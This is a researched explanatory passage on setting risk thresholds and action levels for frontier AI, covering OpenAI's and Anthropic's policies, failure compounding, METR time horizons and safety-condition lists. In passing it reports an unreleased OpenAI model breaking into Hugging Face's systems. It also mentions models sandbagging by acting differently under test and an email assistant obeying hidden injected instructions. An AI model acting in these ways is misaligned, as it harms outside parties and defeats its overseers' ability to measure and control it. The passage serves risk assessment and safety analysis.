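Developers of frontier models, the most advanced AI models, also set limits on a quantity that grows, in this case a model's capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three dangerous capabilities: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and the Critical threshold if it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people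 killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in practice. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

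OpenAI's framework has something like an action level. If a model looks likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI starts work on the safeguards before any formal finding. For self-improvement, the High threshold serves as the action level for Critical. A model reaches High when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, and OpenAI writes that by then it must have made significant progress on the investments it will need at Critical. The framework doesn't estimate how long any of this work takes, so nobody can check whether High comes early enough.

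Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, covers AI that can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher one, CB-2, covers novel weapons. A model reaches it when a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred or so specialists in the world whose expertise is now the main barrier.

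In February, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) set the higher threshold at a model that could significantly help such a team cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. By July, the damage only had to be comparable to COVID-19 or worse, but the model had to replace a scarce expert instead of just helping. Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for automated AI research. The February test was whether a model could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. By July, a model could also meet the threshold by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. These changes may well be improvements, but an assessor who reads "threshold not reached" in two reports a few months apart has to check whether both reports used the same threshold.

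### What happens if the safeguards are late

A company that misses its action level can still stop the growth. The email company could switch off some of the assistant's functions until the new reviewers arrive. The equivalent for an AI developer is a pause, which is the natural fallback because it takes far less preparation than a new safeguard.

Anthropic's original 2023 policy had such a fallback. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. Version 3.0 ended that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it doesn't promise to follow the recommendations if others don't. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections,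 the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is by a leading developer of the new version of Anthropic's policy, who had pushed for the change for about a year. The writer accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing unilaterally, and argues that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work.

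The argument about competitors may be correct, and OpenAI has a similar but narrower clause. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided it says so publicly, stays more protective than the other developer and doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. But a threshold with a flexible consequence protects less than one with a fixed consequence, even if the threshold is in the right place. For each limit, an assessor should record who has to act when it is reached, what they have to do, and whether someone else's conduct can release them from that obligation.

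In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of its next training run from November to January, which gave it six more weeks for staffing and technical changes, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also introduced a 14-day wait before newly trained AI can help with research on future models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argues for slowing down enough to get through the present stage safely. He wants legislation that includes speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. Anthropic had already turned towards limits on speed in October, with a roadmap that treats the pace of research as a policy question separate from the safeguards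 on any one model, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### How OpenAI judged Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, about seven months earlier.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and several days of internal tests. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring for risky actions whenever the model was used as an agent.

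The wording affects how early a company acts when it is uncertain about a model's capability. A company that waits for proof treats the model as safe until its best estimate reaches the threshold, whereas a company using "cannot rule out" acts once the upper end of the plausible range reaches it. If a model might be twice as capable as its tests suggest, the second company acts when test results reach half the threshold.

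On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. It did so partly because, in a separate incident, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large run under new security requirements.

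The formal finding came on 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. A perfect score can't show how far a model's ability exceeds the test, and OpenAI also worried about contamination, since the model might have seen the test material in training. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than its predecessor, and it also found and used two previously unreported flaws that weren't part of the test. In work led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser to run commands on the computer, and it went from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-defended operating system. These last results matter most because the Critical threshold concerns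 unknown flaws, while ExploitBench uses known ones.

OpenAI announced in the same post that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release, and its *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the launch two days later. OpenAI therefore never described Astra as Critical in its published statements without also describing its safeguards as sufficient. This makes the rule about halting development hard to judge, because a developer who delays the finding until the safeguards are ready will never have to halt. The August announcement suggests that OpenAI did not do this, since it restricted its own work while Critical was only a possibility.

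The rules were late as well. In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. The rewrite was still in progress when Axios reported on it in August 2026, and two weeks later OpenAI judged Astra by its 2025 definitions. Writing a standard for Critical safeguards is a countermeasure that takes time, so it needed an action level too. By November, OpenAI was organising its protections by stage. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and further protections at release.

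### Counting back when capability doubles

For a quantity that doubles every $d$ months, the formula for the action level becomes

$$A = T \times 2^{-\tau/d}.$$

If a dangerous capability doubles every four months and safeguards take six months to prepare, work on them has to start when the capability reaches $2^{-1.5}$, or about 35%, of the threshold. If the doubling time is three months, that level falls to 25%. At either level, critics can fairly say that the model is still well short of being able to do what people are worried about.

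Real lead times can be longer than six months. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of developing an automated way to find jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safeguards, and of matching the combined results of everyone in its public reward programme. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives a target date of 1 January 2027 and a completion date of 6 October 2026, so the work took about seven and a half months. If a capability doubles every four months, work on a safeguard that takes that long has to start when the capability is at 27% of the threshold. Planning for the full period up to the target date would have meant starting at about 16%. On the same assumption, a six-week delay to a training run offsets about 27% growth in the capability.

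The lead time should also include the gap between tests. Suppose a developer tests one new model every four months and each is twice as capable as the last. A model at 34% of the threshold falls just below the action level, so the developer does not start work on safeguards. Work starts when the next model reaches 68%, but the one after that crosses the threshold only four months later, two months before the safeguards are ready. The developer therefore has to add the four months between tests to the six months of work, which lowers the action level to $2^{-2.5}$, or 18%. NASA's inspectors had the same difficulty with the shuttle's turbine blades, which could crack at any time between two inspections.

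All of these percentages assume a scale on which "twice as capable" is meaningful, such as the length of task a model can complete. If the threshold were a 40-hour task, work would have to start when a model could complete tasks of about 14 hours. Benchmark scores usually don't provide such a scale, because a model that solves 35% of a test may be one small improvement away from solving 90%. Applying the formula to raw benchmark scores therefore gives a precise number with little meaning.

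### Unknown thresholds, poor proxies and lasting damage

The email company can work out its threshold by counting what its reviewers clear in a day. For frontier AI, Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It asks developers for a strong argument that their systems are safe, called a safety case, which leaves more room for judgement than a test score does. An assessor who knows the threshold only roughly should set the action level by working back from the low end of the estimated range. If the true threshold might be half of the best guess, the action level halves too, and at a four-month doubling time work has to start four months earlier.

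A well-placed threshold is of little use if the measurement is wrong. OpenAI treats its automated tests as proxies and gives them "indicative thresholds", scores which suggest that a model may have reached the actual threshold. It treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what users will later get out of the model, because better tools and prompting methods keep appearing. It also watches for sandbagging, where a model behaves differently in tests than in real use, and would then use a cautious upper bound. People make the final decision by judging all the evidence. This lets experts overrule a bad test, but a company under commercial pressure could also dismiss a sound one, so the reasons for the decision should be written down.

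Some measurements are defined in a way that makes them come too late. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level in self-improvement by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping this up for several months. Several generations would have passed before anyone could confirm it. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, the existence of a superhuman AI research scientist, which is the only one of the two that is useful for deciding when to start work.

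A proxy can also fail when people lower the number without reducing the failures it is meant to track. Suppose the email company's load reaches 329 and the manager, instead of hiring, makes the automatic check less strict. The software now flags a fifth fewer actions, so the load drops to 263, which adds more than four months to the calculated time before hiring has to start. The assistant is making as many mistakes as before, but people see fewer of them. The company should therefore restart the trend whenever it changes how it flags actions, and someone should read a random sample of unflagged actions to see what the check is missing.

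Finally, the right margin depends on whether crossing the threshold can be undone. If the queue is too long for a week, some replies are late and the company may lose a few customers, but an extra shift clears the backlog. A privacy budget cannot be restored once it is spent. OpenAI tracks a capability only if its severe harms would be immediate or impossible to remedy, so its thresholds are in the same category as the privacy budget. An assessor can accept a small margin where recovery is easy, but for permanent harm the margin should cover the worst plausible growth rate and lead time together, as in the last row of the table for the review queue.

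### Sudden jumps from gradual causes

Feedback can make a system fail at a load below its threshold, contrary to what everything so far has assumed. Suppose that when answers take more than four days, impatient customers write again and raise the load by 10%. At a load of 385 a day, the reviewers keep up. Then half of them catch flu for two weeks, answers are delayed past four days, and customers start writing again. The load rises to about 424, which is more than the 400 that the reviewers can clear even after everyone has recovered, so the backlog keeps growing. It would shrink only if the load before repeat messages fell below about 364.

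At loads between 364 and 400, the queue can be either healthy or failing, and a brief disturbance determines which. The safe threshold is therefore 364, and the action level, set four months before the load reaches that threshold, is 299 instead of 329. The load reaches 299 about two months before it reaches 329.

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, applies a general model of such jumps to AI. The number $x$ stands for the state of the system, and $\alpha$ for a parameter that pushes on it, such as computing power or the intensity of attacks. A potential function $V(x;\alpha)$ works like a landscape with a ball on it. The ball rests in a hollow, where

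$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial x} = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\partial^2 V}{\partial x^2} > 0.$$

While $\alpha$ is below a critical value, there is a hollow near zero, which represents safety. As $\alpha$ rises, the hollow gets shallower. At the critical value it disappears, and the ball rolls far away even though $\alpha$ has barely changed.

Perrier's working example, $V = x^3 - \alpha x$, has a hollow only when $\alpha$ is above zero, which is the opposite of what the argument needs. Reversing the sign repairs it. With $V = x^3 + \alpha x$ and $\alpha$ below zero, the ball rests at $x = \sqrt{-\alpha/3}$, and the hollow has a depth of

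$$4\left(\frac{-\alpha}{3}\right)^{3/2}.$$

At $\alpha = -3$, the ball rests at 1 in a hollow 4 deep. At $\alpha = -0.75$, it rests at 0.5 in a hollow only 0.5 deep. Someone watching the ball sees it move halfway towards zero, while the hollow has lost seven eighths of its depth. A random knock can then push the ball over the edge before $\alpha$ reaches its critical value, and lowering $\alpha$ afterwards won't bring it back.

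Perrier also argues that the probability of an extreme loss is essentially the probability that $\alpha$ crosses the critical value. This holds if crossing immediately causes an enormous loss, but not for the square-root growth in Perrier's own example, where the loss starts small and becomes extreme only when $\alpha$ is far beyond the critical value. An assessor would have to know which kind of loss to expect before using the result. The paper shows how a sudden jump could happen, but it contains no data on AI systems to show that they behave this way, and Perrier leaves open what $\alpha$ would be in a real one.

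One practical test based on the model is to measure how fast a system recovers from small disturbances. If the ball rolls back at a speed proportional to the slope, in the repaired example it recovers half as fast at $\alpha = -0.75$ as at $\alpha = -3$. The review queue also recovers more slowly as its daily load rises. Suppose a busy Monday leaves 300 extra flagged actions. At a load of 250 a day, the reviewers have room for 150 more, so they catch up in two days. At 329 they need just over four days, and at 390 they need 30. The manager can therefore treat longer recovery times as an early warning.

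## Estimating the chance of a sudden failure over repeated use

A review queue recovers more and more slowly as it nears its limit, so a manager can treat the slowdown as a warning. A failure that is equally likely on every use gives no such warning. Suppose the email company's assistant opens the wrong record and sends one customer's history to another in 1 task out of 100,000, however long it has been running, and the company gives it 240,000 tasks a year. (Both figures are invented.) The chance that at least one task has gone wrong rises with every task, even though the risk per task stays the same.

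### From one task to a year

It is easiest to start with the chance that nothing goes wrong. If the per-use risk is $p$, one task goes well with probability $1-p$. If the tasks are independent, $n$ of them all go well with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one failure is whatever remains:

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n \approx 1 - e^{-np}.$$

For the assistant, $np = 2.4$ and $P \approx 0.91$. This is Lusser's law applied to a year of tasks instead of the missile's parts.

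| Tasks | Time | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | about a week | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| 20,000 | 1 month | 0.2 | 18% |
| 69,000 | 3.5 months | 0.69 | 50% |
| 120,000 | 6 months | 1.2 | 70% |
| 240,000 | 1 year | 2.4 | 91% |
| 480,000 | 2 years | 4.8 | 99.2% |

People often multiply the risk per use by the number of uses. That works for the first week, but for a full year it gives 240%, which is an expected 2.4 failures and not a probability.

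If the first six months pass without a failure, the chance of one in the next six is still 70%. To lower that, the company has to reduce the risk per use, give the assistant fewer tasks, or reduce the harm one misdirected message can do.

NASA's managers gave the same estimate, one in 100,000, for the chance of losing a shuttle, but the assistant completes 100,000 tasks in five months.

### What a clean test record shows

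In practice nobody hands the company a per-use risk, so it has to estimate one from tests. Suppose it runs 10,000 realistic tasks and sees no failures. The usual way to interpret such a result is to find the risk at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance. With $m$ tests, this 95% upper bound is

$$(1-p)^m = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{m} \approx \frac{3}{m}.$$

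For 10,000 tests, the bound is 3 in 10,000, thirty times the assumed rate. An assistant that bad would misdirect about 72 records a year. (The bound doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being lower. That would also depend on how likely the various rates were before the test.)

With a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the assistant would still get through 10,000 tests without a mistake 90% of the time, so a clean result hardly distinguishes it from a perfect one. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 clean tests, or 15 months of the assistant's normal work. An assistant with exactly that failure rate would pass all 300,000 only 5% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 2.8 million.

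The bound also assumes that the tests are an independent sample of the real work. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), a note from a research group that measures how long a task AI models can complete, estimates that measuring 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each task length. This is consistent with the bound, since 3/300 is 1%. The note warns that a less varied set might not contain the kind of task that the model fails in real use. If the company ran 100 old emails 100 times each, it would have 10,000 runs but perhaps not much more information than from 100 tests.

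Whoever counts the failures must also be able to see them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre on a moving car, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare. If a customer receives a stranger's records and deletes them without telling anyone, the failure stays hidden. If the company's checks catch only half of such mistakes, the upper bound on the failure rate after 10,000 tests with no detected failures is 6 in 10,000 instead of 3.

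### Acceptable risk per what?

The author of the review, who used to assess risks at ExxonMobil, also collected figures that help to show how much risk people accept:

| Case | Harm | Probability | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk routinely accepted in oil and gas | One death | About 1 in 10,000 | One year, from one source |
| NASA's limit | Death of the crew | 1 in 270 | One mission |
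| Crewed launches in practice | Death of the crew | About 1 in 100 | One mission |
| Physicist Arthur Compton's limit for a nuclear bomb igniting the atmosphere | Death of everyone | 3 in 1,000,000 | The project as a whole |
| Median AI expert in a 2023 survey | Human extinction | 5–10% | The whole field, over all time |

The last column matters as much as the probabilities. A refinery worker who spends 40 years at the oil industry's limit runs a total risk of 0.4%, and an astronaut runs nearly the same risk in one mission at NASA's limit. Unlike the limits, the survey figure is the risk experts expect, not one that anyone has agreed to accept.

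MIRI's reviewer concedes that a total risk for a whole field isn't comparable with a yearly risk from one project, but argues that a mature industry facing a comparable risk would halt at once. Spread evenly over 50 years, 5% is about 1 in 1,000 a year, which is still ten times the refinery's limit, and the harm is the death of everyone instead of one person. The 5% itself is more open to criticism than the choice of units, because it rests on arguments and opinions, with no past cases to count.

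The email company can't use any of these limits, because the harm it risks is a breach of privacy. If it decided to accept a 1% chance of a misdirected record per year, the assistant could fail only once in about 24 million tasks. Demonstrating that through testing alone would take about 72 million tests without a failure, so the company would need some other reason to believe the assistant is that reliable.

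### When the risk does not compound

Spreading 5% over 50 years assumes that humanity runs the risk again each year. Some risks don't recur yearly, and for those the yearly formula gives an answer that is too high.

Suppose the email company doesn't know how good its assistant is. With probability one half it is flawless, and otherwise it fails in 2 tasks out of 100,000. The average rate is still 1 in 100,000, but the yearly risk is now

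$$P = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - e^{-4.8}\right) \approx 0.50.$$

The correct method is to work out the yearly risk for each possible rate and then average the results. Putting the average rate into the formula gives 91%. That shortcut can never give too low an answer, because $(1-p)^n$ is a convex function of $p$, and so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)^n\right] \geq \left(1 - \mathbb{E}[p]\right)^n.$$

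The expected number of failures is 2.4 a year in both cases. In the second case, there are none if the assistant is flawless and 4.8 a year if it isn't. An insurer who pays for each misdirected record should charge the same premium in both cases, but the second case is better for a company that a single leak would ruin.

A clean record is also more reassuring here. After six months without a failure, the chance that the assistant is flawed drops from 50% to 8.3%, and the risk of a failure in the next six months is 7.6%. With a known failure rate of 1 in 100,000, that risk would still be 70%. The reassurance lasts only while the assistant stays the same. If the supplier replaced the model every month, and each new one had a separate 50% chance of being flawed, the yearly risk would rise from 50% to 88%.

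A post on the forum LessWrong, *The role of epistemic vs aleatory uncertainty*, takes up the same problem for catastrophic risk. Its writer had previously claimed that if running an AI system called SketchyBot for a month has a 5% chance of destroying the world, running it for five years has a chance of $1 - 0.95^{60}$, or about 95%. The post takes this back. The calculation is valid, the writer now argues, only if the 5% is aleatory uncertainty, meaning randomness like that of a coin toss, which more knowledge can't reduce. Epistemic uncertainty, which is doubt about which model of the world is correct, doesn't compound. Perhaps there is a 95% chance that SketchyBot is completely safe and a 5% chance that it destroys the world on its first day. Then five years are no more dangerous than one day, and anyone still alive on the second day knows that SketchyBot is safe. (The writer wouldn't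 lean on this too heavily for advanced AI, which might behave well until it has an opportunity to do harm.)

Commenters pointed out that random risk doesn't always compound with use, and that risk from ignorance sometimes does. One imagined an AI whose values turn out good or bad by pure chance when someone first turns it on. That risk doesn't compound, and running more copies doesn't add to it. A commenter who works in software operations said that most of the risk comes right after switching on new hardware or deploying new code. Another said that independence is the property that matters, and described a well-meaning AI that fails on 1% of all possible questions. The uncertainty comes from ignorance, because nobody knows which questions those are, but the risk still compounds with each new question and reaches 63% after 100.

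Independence between runs seems to be the right test. The labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are unreliable, since Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci find in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* that popular definitions of them contradict each other. An assessor can instead ask what is new in each run. More runs add little risk if they all depend on the same unknown fact about the system, but the risk compounds if each run brings a new question or a new random choice.

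Many real risks are a mixture. Suppose SketchyBot has a 4% chance of a flaw that destroys the world within the first month, and otherwise carries a 1% risk every month. The first month is still about 5% risky, but the five-year figure is 47%, roughly midway between the two simple answers. *The role of epistemic vs aleatory uncertainty* still gives a lot of weight to a roughly constant risk for every second an AI runs. The commenter who raised independence would prefer people to estimate the chance that a system *ever* becomes dangerous, because people have better intuitions about that. The reply was that a rate is still useful, since people might run a system only briefly, and a danger that lies mostly in the future leaves time to prepare.

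### Encryption with random nonces

Engineers can calculate the odds of one sudden failure in encryption. Preuß Mattsson's *Collision Attacks on Galois/Counter Mode (GCM)* describes AES-GCM as the most widely used algorithm for both keeping messages secret and detecting tampering. Each message needs a secret key and a nonce, a number that must never occur twice with the same key. The key and nonce together generate a stream of random-looking bits, which the software combines with the message. Two messages with the same key and nonce get the same stream, so an eavesdropper can cancel it out and see how the messages differ. A repeated nonce may also expose the subkey that guards against forged messages, according to the *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) from NIST, the US standards agency.

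One repeat is enough to do this, and the messages before it don't weaken the protection at all. But many systems choose each nonce at random from $2^{96}$ possibilities. Message number $k$ can clash with any of the $k-1$ messages before it, so its risk is $(k-1)/2^{96}$. Over $q$ messages, the chance of a repeat adds up to about

$$\frac{q^2}{2^{97}}.$$

NIST limits each key to $2^{32}$ random nonces, or about 4.3 billion. At that limit, the chance of a repeated nonce is $2^{-33}$, about 1 in 8.6 billion. At 240,000 messages a year, the email company would take almost 18,000 years to reach the limit. A large service that encrypts a million messages a second would reach it in 72 minutes.

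The per-use risk isn't constant here, so $1-(1-p)^n$ doesn't apply as it stands. Doubling the number of messages quadruples the risk, but a new key resets the count to zero. For $2^{42}$ messages under one key, the chance of a repeat is 1 in 8,192. Splitting them among 1,024 keys lowers it to about 1 in 8.4 million. In effect, NIST's limit is an action level from the gradual model applied to a categorical failure. Engineers use it to decide when to change the key, although nothing breaks at message number $2^{32}$.

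Participants at two NIST workshops called the limit a significant problem, and engineers have several ways around it. One is to generate nonces with a counter, which avoids repeats altogether. However, Gueron notes in *DNDK-GCM* (2026) that keeping track of the count can be burdensome and error-prone. For instance, a server restored from an old backup might resume from an old number and start repeating nonces immediately. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, derives a new key for each encryption, which lets customers encrypt far more than $2^{32}$ messages. NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposes a wider version of the algorithm with 192-bit nonces, which would allow $2^{64}$ messages per key and keep the chance of a repeat to at most $2^{-64}$.

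### Do AI agents fail at a constant rate?

The risk for random nonces follows from their design, but for an AI agent, we need data to check whether a constant failure rate is even roughly right. The most useful data come from METR, which rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

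Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Doubling a task's length then squares the chance of success, so an agent that has a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two. The hypothesis also fixes the ratio between the horizons:

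$$\frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32.$$

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had horizons of 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord thought this was close enough given the noise in the data.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview fits a constant failure rate less well. Its 50% horizon is at least 16 hours, so a constant rate predicts an 80% horizon of at least 5.2 hours. The measured 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). At that task length, a constant rate predicts a success rate of at least 87%, rather than 80%.

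A mixture of easy and hard tasks could explain the gap even if the failure rate is constant within every task. Suppose half the tasks are hard, and the model's chance of success on them halves with every 4.5 hours of task length. The other half are easy, and its chance of success on them halves with every 125 hours. On tasks of 3 hours 6 minutes, the model would succeed on 62% of the hard ones and 98% of the easy ones, or 80% overall. On 16-hour tasks, it would succeed on 8.5% of the hard ones and 91.5% of the easy ones, or 50% overall. These half-lives are invented, but they reproduce both Mythos horizons. The long tasks that the model completes are mostly easy ones, so the average failure rate per minute falls with task length even though the rate within each task stays constant.

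METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives direct evidence of such a mixture for an earlier model, GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. METR runs each task six times. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, GPT-5 would be expected to succeed all six times on only 1 task in 64.

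Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a parameter $\kappa$ to the constant-rate model:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}}.$$

Here $S(t)$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the time scale. When $\kappa = 1$ the failure rate is constant, and when $\kappa$ is below 1 the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found $\kappa$ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for humans. The Mythos horizons imply a $\kappa$ of at most 0.69. In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* accepted that the rate falls and dropped the assumption that it is constant.

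Ord and Hamilton both lean towards attributing the decline to how agents work, for instance to humans being better at correcting their own mistakes. The data don't establish this because, as Hamilton points out, task length and difficulty are strongly correlated in METR's suite, and a mixture of difficulties would also push $\kappa$ below 1. The two explanations call for different precautions. If agents become more reliable as they go, the early steps need the most checking. If the tasks vary in difficulty, the company should find the hard ones.

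The Mythos result also has weaknesses. METR warns on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks are that long. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. The constant rate would fit if the true 50% horizon of Mythos were about 9.6 hours. An error that large is possible, since METR's 95% range for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. For comparison, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a modelling mistake that had changed recent models' horizons by at most about 20%. METR corrected it before publishing the Mythos figures.

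The two horizons are also not independent measurements. METR fits one curve with two parameters to all of a model's results and calculates both horizons from it, so doing better on very long tasks can lower the 80% horizon. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average slope of about 0.6 for these curves, which implies that the 80% horizon is 0.20 times the 50% horizon. The ratio for Mythos, at most 0.19, is therefore ordinary. The better evidence against a constant failure rate is that all the models in Hamilton's analysis depart from it in the same direction.

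The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. For a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the three candidates give:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 5.2 hours | 14 minutes |
| METR's curve with average slope | 3.2 hours | 5 minutes |
| Weibull with $\kappa = 0.6$ | 2.4 hours | 50 seconds |

Ord reports an even wider gap between the last two curves, with a 99% horizon one twentieth as long under the Weibull. Both curves fit the existing data about equally well, and Hamilton estimates that distinguishing them at failure rates near 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. The email company needs failure rates far below that, so it can't learn much about the risk of a misdirected record from a published time horizon.

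But the company can look for the hard tasks. Suppose the assistant confuses records only when two customers have the same name, which happens in 1 task out of 100, and that it then picks the wrong record 1 time in 1,000. The average risk per task is still 1 in 100,000, and the yearly risk is still 91%, because about 2,400 of these tasks arrive each year. But the company could give them to a person, at about ten per working day, and this particular mistake would stop. Finding the fault would also take far fewer tests. A random set of 10,000 tests includes only about 100 with shared names and usually doesn't reveal the fault. Testing 3,000 tasks with shared names would have a 95% chance of revealing it.

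## Finding the conditions that safety cannot do without

The email company could test for mix-ups between customers of the same name only once somebody had thought of shared names. Every other safety condition has the same problem. A condition that nobody has written down gets no test, and it can stay at zero for years behind a good overall score. For a categorical risk, an assessor should therefore start with a list and work through four steps:

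1. Choose one harm and list every condition that has to hold to prevent it.
2. Ask of each condition whether the harm could follow if that condition alone failed.
3. Test the conditions that get a "yes" directly, starting with any that nobody has ever tested.
4. Spend effort on the weakest.

### Making the list

Listing safety conditions works better when builders start from what the system can do, because they otherwise tend to name the protections they have built. *Security Mindset*, an essay by someone who has attacked and defended computer systems for a living since 2000 (not Yudkowsky's dialogue), applies this approach to "user stories", the short descriptions software teams write of something a customer wants to do. The writer asked teams to add at least three "abuser stories" to each one. If the user story is that customers can pay online, for example, an abuser story might be that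 someone tries to pay −$100.

An assessor who applies the rule to the assistant's power to look up records might imagine a stranger who writes in a customer's name, a former employee whose login still works, and two customers called Maria Jensen. The assessor then turns each scenario into a condition by asking what would have to be true for it to end harmlessly.

The essay warns against stopping at the minimum of three stories and against listing attacks instead of conditions. Its writer tested one organisation's website every year and reported the same hole each time, because the developers kept blocking the latest attack without fixing the cause. Similarly, "the assistant rejects the phrase that fooled it last month" blocks only a known attack, whereas the condition "the mail server refuses every address that isn't on file" also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

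Here is part of an invented list for the email company, where the harm is that customer records reach a stranger:

| Safety condition | Does harm follow if it alone fails? | Direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Only authorised staff know the database password | Yes | Search public documents and code for it |
| Former employees can't log in | Yes | Try the account of someone who left last month |
| The assistant opens the right customer's record | Yes, unless the software happens to flag the draft | Give it customers with the same name |
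| The assistant ignores instructions hidden in emails | No, if the mail server refuses unlisted addresses | Send it harmless hidden instructions |
| The mail server refuses unlisted addresses | No, if the assistant ignores hidden instructions | Send a message to an unlisted address |

Of the last two conditions, the assistant's resistance to hidden instructions is a much weaker backup for the mail server's refusal than it seems. The assistant obeys 2% of hidden instructions, and a stranger can write as often as they like. The chance that it ignores all of 200 attempts is $0.98^{200}$, or just under 2%. Against a persistent stranger, safety therefore can't do without the mail server's refusal, regardless of its entry in the table. An assessor should ask the question in the second column twice, first assuming that everything else works perfectly and then assuming that it works as well as it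 really does over the whole period.

A direct test checks the condition itself. For example, a failed attempt to log in to a former employee's account is direct evidence that the account is closed, but a written policy of closing such accounts is not. Some direct tests take a minute and give a yes or no answer. Others, like the one with shared names, can only put an upper bound on a failure rate.

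### The stolen key in the Storm-0558 intrusion

In May and June 2023, a hacking group got into Microsoft-hosted mailboxes at 22 organisations and the personal accounts of about 500 people connected with them. The victims included the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The fullest public account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), written by a US government panel that investigated major cyber incidents. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and the board associates it with the Chinese government.

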